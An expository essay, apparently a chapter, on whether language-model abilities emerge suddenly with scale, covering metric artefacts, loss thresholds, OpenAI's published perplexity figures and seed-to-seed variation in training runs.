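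I is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and is negative if the highest came from a smaller model than the lowest. A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. Suppose six models score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Every step is 10, so both measures equal 5. If the scores are instead 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, the total gain is the same but the median step is only 1, so breakthroughness rises to 50. The one big step raises the mean, so linearity falls to 2.4. Neither measure accounts for how much the models differ in size, so a step from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters counts the same as one from 13 to 175 billion.

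Wei and colleagues relied on judgement instead. Two of them went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks and agreed on which had stayed near chance and then risen well above it. They listed 58 tasks as improving smoothly and 25 as jumping with the largest models of GPT-3 or LaMDA, a Google family built for dialogue. More tasks jumped only with PaLM, and some stayed flat for every model. Another 40 fitted no category, for example because they had too few questions.

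Wei's group found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. The proportion of tasks that jumped was highest for analogies, word senses and truthfulness, and fairly low for arithmetic, although some of the earliest reported jumps were in arithmetic. The sorting was also debatable, since the group classified a task about the periodic table as improving smoothly, but the Stanford group later reproduced BIG-Bench's curve for it as an example of a published jump.

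The survey also used tests from outside BIG-Bench. Its lists of abilities and model sizes together show how much model size increased across each jump.

| Test | Models | Largest size that failed | Smallest size that succeeded | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times |
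| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU, 30 of its subjects | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 8.7 times |

GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM without making that change, and the largest version scored above chance. The original diagnosis was reasonable, but the proposed change proved unnecessary, which is a good reason to distrust even plausible explanations of what a model of a given size cannot do.

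### What a handful of sizes can establish

These comparisons are good evidence that capability rises with scale, because within each family the developers kept the design much the same and the larger models did better on a wide range of tests.

Gopher's MMLU scores show that the largest model did far better than the smaller ones, but they are much weaker evidence that the rise is sudden. Gopher scored near the chance level of 25% at 7.1 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion, and DeepMind had no model in between. That gap is a little over five doublings in size, so a steady gain of six or seven points per doubling would have produced the same two scores. The smaller Gopher models were all near chance, so the curve must bend somewhere, but these scores don't show how sharply.

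The usual chart also exaggerates some bends, because it gives each tenfold increase in size the same width. The program-writing score roughly doubled when the model doubled in size. If the score were proportional to size, it would have been 0.6% for a model a tenth as large and 0.06% for one a hundredth as large. That relationship would be a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on the usual chart it would look like a long flat stretch followed by a leap. In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei answers this criticism by redrawing one of the arithmetic curves on an ordinary axis, where it still rises sharply between about 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defends the usual axis because developers increase model size by multiples. Both points are fair, but the redrawn curve covers only one task.

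In some model families, the larger models were also trained on more data. Google trained the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA on 132 billion tokens and the 137-billion-parameter version on 674 billion. A jump in scores between these two models could come from the extra parameters, the extra data or both. The same is true of Chinchilla, whose largest version had almost seven times as many training tokens as the next largest. Wei and colleagues concluded that answering questions in Persian required both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters.

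The scale at which an ability appears is also not fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, even though PaLM used less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this, but testing each factor separately would have been too expensive, and nobody had done it. Training techniques can also change the threshold. Instruction tuning first seemed to harm models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and to help only at around 100 billion, but other researchers soon made it work at 11 billion with a different architecture. People also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to much larger models.

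Each point on a chart of benchmark scores against model size usually comes from a single training run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that repeated runs of the same small model can differ enough to turn a smooth curve into a jump.

### How a smooth improvement turns into a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that a model can improve smoothly while its score jumps. According to Stanford HAI's news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), the idea began when Rylan Schaeffer, a graduate student, noticed during a lecture on emergent abilities that they seemed to appear under particular ways of scoring.

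They start from the scaling law. As a model grows, its loss falls smoothly, so the probability p that it gets a token right rises smoothly. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that a grader gives credit only if all of them are right. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of a fully correct answer is about p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

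| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising p from 0.60 to 0.80 adds only about 10 points to the all-or-nothing score, while the smaller increase from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. The average number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls at a constant rate as p rises. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

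Mistakes often occur together. A model that fails to carry a one, for example, will often get two digits wrong. Fully correct answers are therefore more common than p^L, which assumes independent mistakes, would predict for the same average accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe one step of their derivation as an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry". The formula predicts the shape of the curve well but exact scores poorly.

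With that caution, we can apply it backwards to GPT-3's three-digit sums, treating each answer as three one-digit tokens. A score below 1% then means that fewer than 22% of the digits were right, a score of 8% means about 43%, and a score of 80% means about 93%. Going from 8% to 80% therefore takes a rise of 50 points in digit accuracy, over nearly four doublings in size. That is a fast improvement, but the smaller model was already getting many of the digits right.

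Multiple-choice questions require only one correct token or option, so p^L cannot explain jumps there. Those jumps can come from the grading, which usually counts an answer as correct if the model gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. Schaeffer and colleagues instead use the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right one. The same change moves the Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.24.

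*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of the argument. If Z is a continuous score and a test counts a success only when Z exceeds a pass mark τ, the test measures the probability that Z > τ, and a gradual change in Z can look like a sudden jump. But a pass mark alone does not make the score on a whole test jump. If models start passing different questions at different sizes, the average still rises gradually. A steep rise in the average means that models started passing many questions at about the same size, which the pass mark does not explain.

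Wei and colleagues had examined the probabilities that models gave to right and wrong answers on three multiple-choice tasks. Larger models gave higher probabilities to both. The two separated only at a certain model size, where accuracy rose sharply. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found something similar in OPT, Meta's family of models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Across 74 BIG-Bench tasks, larger models gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong options, and performance improved as the two gradually diverged. A smooth rise in the probability of the right answer may therefore be little help in predicting when it will overtake the alternatives.

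Small tests can also make a rare ability look absent. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model with a true success rate of 0.6%, as in the first row of the table, has about a 55% chance of getting every question wrong. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 60 right. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined closely, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions, so each one was worth about three percentage points.

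### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested these predictions on the GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's paid service, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt, although CSET's summary describes three-digit addition. When the researchers scored each answer as wholly right or wrong, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the jump disappeared and performance improved steadily.

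They then wrote more test questions. With enough of them, every model scored above chance even under the all-or-nothing rule, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer about as fast as p^L predicts. This result damages the original claim more than the evidence for smooth improvement does, because Wei and colleagues had defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack, and here the smaller models had it but rarely succeeded. The evidence for smooth improvement is weaker because it comes from only four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the last two, and could miss abrupt changes between them.

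The second test used published BIG-Bench results, since outsiders could not run most of the other models. The researchers applied BIG-Bench's own breakthrough measure and found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 metrics. In Wei's hand-sorted list, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the jumps: multiple-choice grade and exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right. These figures suggest that the jumps depend on the metric, but they are harder to interpret without knowing how many of all the BIG-Bench results used those two metrics. If nearly every task did, nearly every jump would appear under them whatever its cause. To avoid this problem, the researchers took tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored the same models with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

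*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also warns that some jumps would probably appear by chance, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. More than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper wrongly puts the total at about a million).

For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any, in networks that process images. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. They then defined a metric that counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image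 in a group correctly.

The vision experiments show that the choice of metric can produce a jump in scores. Showing that it produced a particular jump in a language model requires rescoring that model's own outputs, as was done with GPT-3 and LaMDA. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim in the paper, saying that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer made a broader claim to Stanford HAI, saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". According to CSET, the House Science Committee went further and described the survey by Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

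### How far the objection reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues challenge the claim that abilities appear suddenly. They also weaken the claim that abilities are unpredictable, because a smooth curve is easier to extend than a flat one that suddenly turns upward. They accept that capability rises with scale, and their argument depends on this, as it begins with a loss that falls as models grow. The argument doesn't address whether anyone designed the abilities, since giving a model partial credit for sums does not write an addition procedure into it.

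But researchers cannot extend a curve for an ability they never thought to measure, and changing the metric does not help. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts any text as input, so its makers may not learn of an ability until a user writes a prompt that brings it out. They give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose developers had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any subject.

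Wei replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. If someone asks for 15 + 23, 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. CSET agrees that a model that can almost do a task is often little more useful than one that cannot do it at all. This is right about usefulness, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny it. But it changes the claim, because the most interesting reading of "emergence" had been that something changed suddenly inside the model, and usefulness can jump without such a change.

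A harder problem for the objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues chose a smooth metric, token edit distance, after other people had found jumps on the same tasks, and applied it to models that already existed. A forecaster would have to pick the metric in advance, predict its value for a model nobody had trained, and convert that value into the score people care about. In 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this worked, though he thought it would be very significant if it did. His own group had found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use the loss to predict where the scores would jump. Later researchers have attempted such forecasts, with mixed results.

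For some tasks, it is hard to think of a suitable metric. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, so that researchers could judge whether the model helped. Partial success at addition can be measured by counting correct digits, but an attack plan has no obvious equivalent that would improve smoothly from one model to the next.

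The computer scientist Boaz Barak develops this point in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory (2023). He accepts the Stanford group's arithmetic and compares it to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height is close to a metre. But he denies that all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks consist of a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin everything that follows, so the all-or-nothing requirement is part of the task itself and changing the metric doesn't remove it.

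A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of its attempts. At 98% reliability per step it finishes 36%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better, but the curve keeps its general shape. If researchers knew the steps and could test each one, they could forecast the rise. But Barak argues that we often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone or anything has solved it. So even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we might not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

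This seems to me the best account of what the arithmetic implies.

On this view, p^L can explain why a score jumps even if no one could have predicted the jump. The remaining disagreement is about whether researchers can find the steps in time, which experiments can settle.

Chain-of-thought prompting, one of Wei's favourite examples, asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the LaMDA models, this beat answering directly only at around 100 billion parameters, and it made small models' results worse. Wei thinks that small models confuse themselves when they try to reason at length. A long chain also gives an unreliable model more chances to go wrong, so a gradual gain in reliability per step could make the technique start to help.

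Other jumps are harder to attribute to the metric. For three tasks that require written answers, Wei and colleagues rescored the results with every metric BIG-Bench provided, including some that give partial credit, and the scores still rose sharply at the same model size. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their simulations, two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and the related metric ROUGE, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%, which could make gradual improvement look sudden. They don't offer a similar explanation for BLEURT, another partial-credit metric that Wei and colleagues used.

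Loss has no pass mark, so a bend in the loss is stronger evidence than a jump in the score that the change doesn't depend on the metric. On a task that involved converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, Wei points to a large kink in LaMDA's loss at the size where the score jumped. He also cites tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. The p^L formula cannot produce that pattern from a steady improvement, because p^L rises whenever p does. Whatever the metric, the models' answers must have got worse in some way before they improved.

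*From Approximation to Emergence* lists further checks for any claimed jump, such as varying the prompts, removing the worked examples and separating easy questions from hard ones. Few of the cases from 2022 had undergone all of these checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since researchers have now seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples. Some of that evidence comes from plotting ability against a model's loss instead of its size. Du and colleagues, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, did this and found tipping points that remained under continuous metrics.

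## Capability measured against prediction loss, from small models to the frontier

Plotting capability against model size can mislead, because two models of the same size may have learned very different amounts. Meta's LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on MMLU. Meta used less compute than OpenAI had, but trained on more text and filtered it better. Training compute is also an unreliable measure of how much a model has learned, since Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same amount.

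Several groups have therefore plotted capability against prediction loss. Two models that predict text equally well may also be equally good at exams and arithmetic, whatever their size.

That isn't guaranteed, because the pretraining loss L averages over all the training text and can fall while the loss ℓ on a particular answer does not. The probability that a model gives that answer is e^(−ℓ). Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, add that when the training text contains nothing like the question, ℓ depends on how well the model generalises. How well it generalises may vary with its size even when L doesn't.

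### Scores that leave chance at the same loss

Du's group, at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, tested the idea by training more than 30 models from scratch. All the models used the same architecture, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same mix of text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. Over 93% of the documents appeared only once in training, so the models' training loss was close to their loss on unseen text.

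The researchers trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively. They saved and tested a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, which gives roughly 60 to 70 points per run, compared with a handful per model family in the charts of 2022. They also trained 28 smaller models on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, with a learning-rate schedule matched to the length of each run.

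The models took twelve tests, one in English and one in Chinese for each of six kinds of task. The table gives the Pearson correlation between score and loss in the three long runs. A value of −1 would mean the points lay exactly on a straight line sloping downward.

| Task | Tests | Scores as the loss fell | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA, NLPCC-KBQA | Rose from the start | −0.994, −0.982 |
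| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag, ClozeT | Rose from the start | −0.994, −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE, C3 | Rose from the start | −0.963, −0.993 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande, CLUEWSC | Rose from the start | −0.988, −0.972 |
| School and professional exams | MMLU, C-Eval | Flat until about 2.2 | −0.903, −0.884 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K, GSM8K in Chinese | Flat until about 2.2 | −0.874, −0.829 |

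On each test, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, the models' TriviaQA scores were indistinguishable. When the researchers plotted the same scores against compute, the models formed separate curves on most tests. This is good evidence that, with the data held fixed, loss summarises a model's progress better than compute does.

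Unlike on the other tests, every model stayed at chance on the exams and the word problems until its loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9. Accuracy on MMLU, for instance, stayed around 25%, the score for guessing among four options, and then began to climb. The shared threshold is surprising because the four tests differ in language, subject and form of answer. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the delay, because RACE also uses multiple-choice exam questions and scores on it rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty made the difference, since RACE supplies an article to answer from and MMLU does not.

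The evidence for the threshold is limited to the three long runs, because none of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four tests. In those runs, scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2, but they rise gradually rather than jumping as the loss keeps falling.

Du and colleagues propose a new definition based on these results. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They write the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, as

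score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. The formula explains why an ability has no fixed size at which it appears. Suppose that η is 2.2 and that models follow the corrected scaling law given earlier. A model trained on 100 billion tokens would need about 6.6 billion parameters to reach the threshold. With 300 billion tokens it would need 2.8 billion, and with 1.4 trillion only 1.5 billion. These sizes are illustrative, because the law's constants and the value 2.2 come from different training data. But a threshold of this kind could explain why PaLM passed some tests at 62 billion parameters that GPT-3 failed at 175 billion.

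Once researchers know the loss threshold for a capability, they can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model needs to cross it. Finding the threshold is harder, because scores that are still at chance don't show how much further the loss must fall.

### Whether the bend survives a continuous metric

Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates apparent jumps. To test this, Du's group rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two metrics that give partial credit. The probability the model assigned to the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score result is harder to interpret, because the score improved both before and after the threshold.

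The researchers argue that the early improvement has nothing to do with knowing the answers. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither uses the question at all. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Only a score below 0.75 shows that it has learned something about the questions, and the models reached such scores only after passing the loss threshold.

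This reasoning also weakens one of the best results of Schaeffer and colleagues, the disappearance of BIG-Bench jumps under the Brier score. Du and colleagues believe that Schaeffer's group divided each score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five, and only the largest model did better than guessing. The smooth curves would then show small models getting better at guessing. The objection depends on an inference about the calculation, which anyone with the original data could check.

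MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a score near 25% is about 0.4 points. Even a small improvement over guessing would have been detectable, so the size of the test is also unlikely to explain the flat stretch.

The word problems are weaker evidence than the exams, where the bend is hard to attribute to the metric. On the word problems, the models had to write out their reasoning and got credit only if the answer matched exactly, and Du's group did not rescore these tests with a continuous metric. A steady gain in the reliability of each step could therefore still explain the flat stretch in the scores. Three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had reported as emergent also showed a bend, though only under their usual scoring.

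Results from other developers' models support the general link between loss and ability but can't be used to test the threshold. Du and colleagues read LLaMA's losses and scores off Meta's published charts. On six tests, models from 7 to 65 billion parameters mostly followed the same curve. During the first tenth of its training, however, the largest model did worse than smaller models at the same loss, which the researchers suggest may be because Meta smoothed its charts. Results for Pythia, a family of open models with published copies from different points in training, also fell on shared curves. But even the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released the copies of LLaMA from during training that the test would need.

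### Comparing models from different developers

A loss of 2.2 has no fixed meaning outside the models that Du's group trained, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. Researchers can correct for the tokenizer by measuring bits per character, which is the number of bits needed to store a text divided by its number of characters. A model that gives the next token a probability p can be used to store that token in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means better compression.

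Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average four characters, while another has a loss of 2.5 and its tokens average five. Both predict the text equally well, at about 0.72 bits per character, even though the second model's loss looks much worse.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues compared models' average bits per character on several bodies of text with their average benchmark scores in three areas, and found a nearly linear relationship. The correlation was also strong on individual tests, at −0.951 for TriviaQA, −0.890 for MMLU and −0.881 for HellaSwag. For each coding benchmark it was −0.9 or stronger. The correlation was stronger when the text resembled the test more closely. Replacing web pages with textbooks changed the MMLU correlation from −0.890 to −0.930.

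Huang and colleagues overstate the linear relationship by calling it a universal principle. Many curves look straight over a short range, and a benchmark score cannot rise past 100% or keep falling below chance. Their straight line for MMLU is compatible with Du's bend if most of the models they tested were already past the bend.

The link between loss and ability depends on the training data more than either result suggests. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal ability if their pretraining data is the same. The link is looser when the data differs. Shin and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, changed the pretraining text and found that low perplexity did not always bring good performance on tasks demonstrated in the prompt. The translation experiments with poorly matched pretraining text, described earlier, are another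 example.

Part of what looks like general ability may reflect how well the vocabulary of the training text happens to cover the test. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares how often individual words occur in the pretraining data and in benchmark questions, ignoring their order. Scores tended to be higher when the word frequencies matched more closely. Larger training sets still helped when the match was about equally close, so overlap isn't the only factor.

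*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier studies treated code as a kind of natural language. Code follows strict syntax rules and expresses abstractions through formally defined functions and classes, so a relationship found in ordinary prose may not hold for code. This matters for the most detailed figures any leading company has published, which are OpenAI's measurements of its models on code.

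### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal pretraining measurements in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They give the log-perplexity, or loss, of models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test data is a fixed sample of the company's own code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose these measurements because OpenAI relies on them most, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

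Microsoft soon added a figure for its own model, MAI-2 Base. In the table, the average probability is e raised to the power of minus the log-perplexity. This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual for loss.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Model | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
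| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| 0.819 | 44% | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | None given |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Later OpenAI models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A later OpenAI model | New results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Expected in future | Unknown |

If the logarithms were in base 2, GPT-3.5's figure would be 50% and that of the model at 0.76 would be 59%. In either case the average is a geometric mean, which low probabilities pull down sharply. A model that gives one token a probability of 90% and the next 10% averages 30%, not 50%. So the figures don't mean that GPT-4 guessed 40% of the tokens correctly.

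The gain of ten percentage points, which took several years of work, compounds over a passage. Reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 multiplies the average probability of each token by about 1.26. Over 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, that makes the model's probability for the exact passage about ten billion times higher. A working program doesn't have to match one exact passage, so this increase doesn't translate directly into ability, but it shows why a small change in average loss could matter a great deal on long tasks.

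OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, Pachocki writes in the post, answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly.

He says that developers mostly draw on abilities that come from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and then use post-training to bring out the ones they want. His example is GPT-4, which could already reason productively in steps before OpenAI trained specifically for that ability to make its reasoning models. He writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be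 testing for them.

So the person with perhaps the best view of OpenAI's loss curve claims to know roughly when something new will appear, but not what it will be. This is a weak forecast because almost any impressive result from the next model would seem to confirm it, and he names no ability whose absence would count against it.

### What one company's series can establish

OpenAI's figures show which models had an ability, but not the loss at which it appeared. If GPT-3.5 could not use chain-of-thought reasoning productively and GPT-4 could, the change came at a loss somewhere between 0.99 and 0.91, and it may have been gradual. Du's group could see a bend because they tested dozens of copies from each training run. The post also doesn't tie its abilities to scores on a fixed test. "Fluent conversation" has no agreed pass mark, and OpenAI made the original ChatGPT with both pretraining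 and post-training.

Over the years OpenAI also changed the amount of compute, the data and the post-training methods it used for its models, so any quantity that improved over the same period would correlate with the growth in ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but denies that it shows the lower loss caused them.

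The middle of the series is the strongest evidence against treating loss as a full measure of ability. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time. He attributes nearly all of the progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models. In the list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces from his post, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

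OpenAI's use of pretraining compute is consistent with this pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Companies were short of chips and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steeper progress of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute.

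The flat stretch could also be partly an artefact of a change in tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total penalty would be spread over fewer tokens. That increase is more than half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An uncorrected change of this kind would have hidden real progress, and measuring loss in bits per character would show whether it did.

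The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out data is small. Private code is a sensible choice in that a model is less likely to have seen it in training than public web text. But a small sample from a single company may contain habits of style that some models learn better than others. Such a sample is also a narrow test of general ability. Pachocki himself calls code a poor proxy for the ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the early end of any such series is the least reliable.

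Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this data (the constant E in the scaling law) either. If this floor were 0.60, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same reduction would remove about 17%. Pachocki argues that smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. That is plausible, but while the floor is unknown, the theory allows a leap in ability to follow either a large or a small improvement in loss.

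Microsoft's figure could lead to a better test. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used the same tokenizer, so their scores are directly comparable. According to *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, MAI-2 Base has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each input. Microsoft was still post-training it in October 2026.

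If loss largely determines ability, Microsoft should get results similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's with similar post-training. A large shortfall would suggest that the data or the post-training matters more. The comparison would still be biased if OpenAI trains its models on other parts of its own code, because that would make the held-out part easier for them to predict than for Microsoft's model. A cleaner experiment would repeat the experiment by Du's group at a larger scale. OpenAI could take copies saved during a single pretraining run, give them the same post-training and test them all on the same problems.

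Comparisons with other companies will be harder. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which corrects for the tokenizer much as bits per character does. He also suggests finding other test data, since Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use this set. Researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

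These weaknesses matter because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a concrete milestone. PYMNTS notes that he did not specify a first limit or a date. The other measurements would be essential, since a limit on perplexity alone, set just below GPT-4's score in 2023, would have done little to slow the gains OpenAI made through post-training over the next two and a half years.

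## Repeated training runs, and what changes inside a model when a skill appears

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models that their developers trained only once. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, and a number called the random seed fixes them. If engineers train the same architecture on the same data with a different seed, they get a different network. Its average loss will usually be close to the original's, but it may have learned a skill that the original lacks, and a chart with one run per size can't show this difference.

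### Two clusters of runs

Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers to add long numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The training sums had at most 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model could succeed only by learning a method that works on longer sums than those in its training data. To make this feasible, the researchers labelled the digit positions and had the models write each answer backwards, starting with the units digit.

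All the smallest models failed the test. At many larger sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low cluster, although every model of a given size had the same design and training settings.

An invented example shows how this affects a chart. Suppose a team trains ten seeds at each of three sizes and gets these results:

| Model size (invented) | Runs that succeed | Score of a successful run | Score of a failed run | Average of all ten |
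|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 of 10 | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| Medium | 4 of 10 | 75% | 5% | 33% |
| Large | 6 of 10 | 90% | 5% | 56% |

The average rises fairly steadily. But a developer who can afford only one run per size gets one of the ten results at random for each size. There is a 29% chance of scores of 5%, 5% and 90%, which look like an ability that suddenly appears in the large model. There is a 19% chance of 5%, 75% and 90%, which puts the jump one size earlier, and a 5% chance of 60%, 75% and 90%, which looks gradual. There is a 28% chance that a larger model scores lower than a smaller one, and a 19% chance that all three models fail.

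Zhao and colleagues found real examples of both kinds of curve. In a second task, the models had to count from one number to another, with up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. The researchers trained models from 250 seeds at each size and scored each seed's curve with BIG-Bench's measures of breakthroughness and linearity. Seed 93 gave the sharpest jump and seed 205 the steadiest rise. Seed 93 has no special tendency to produce jumps, because the starting parameters a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

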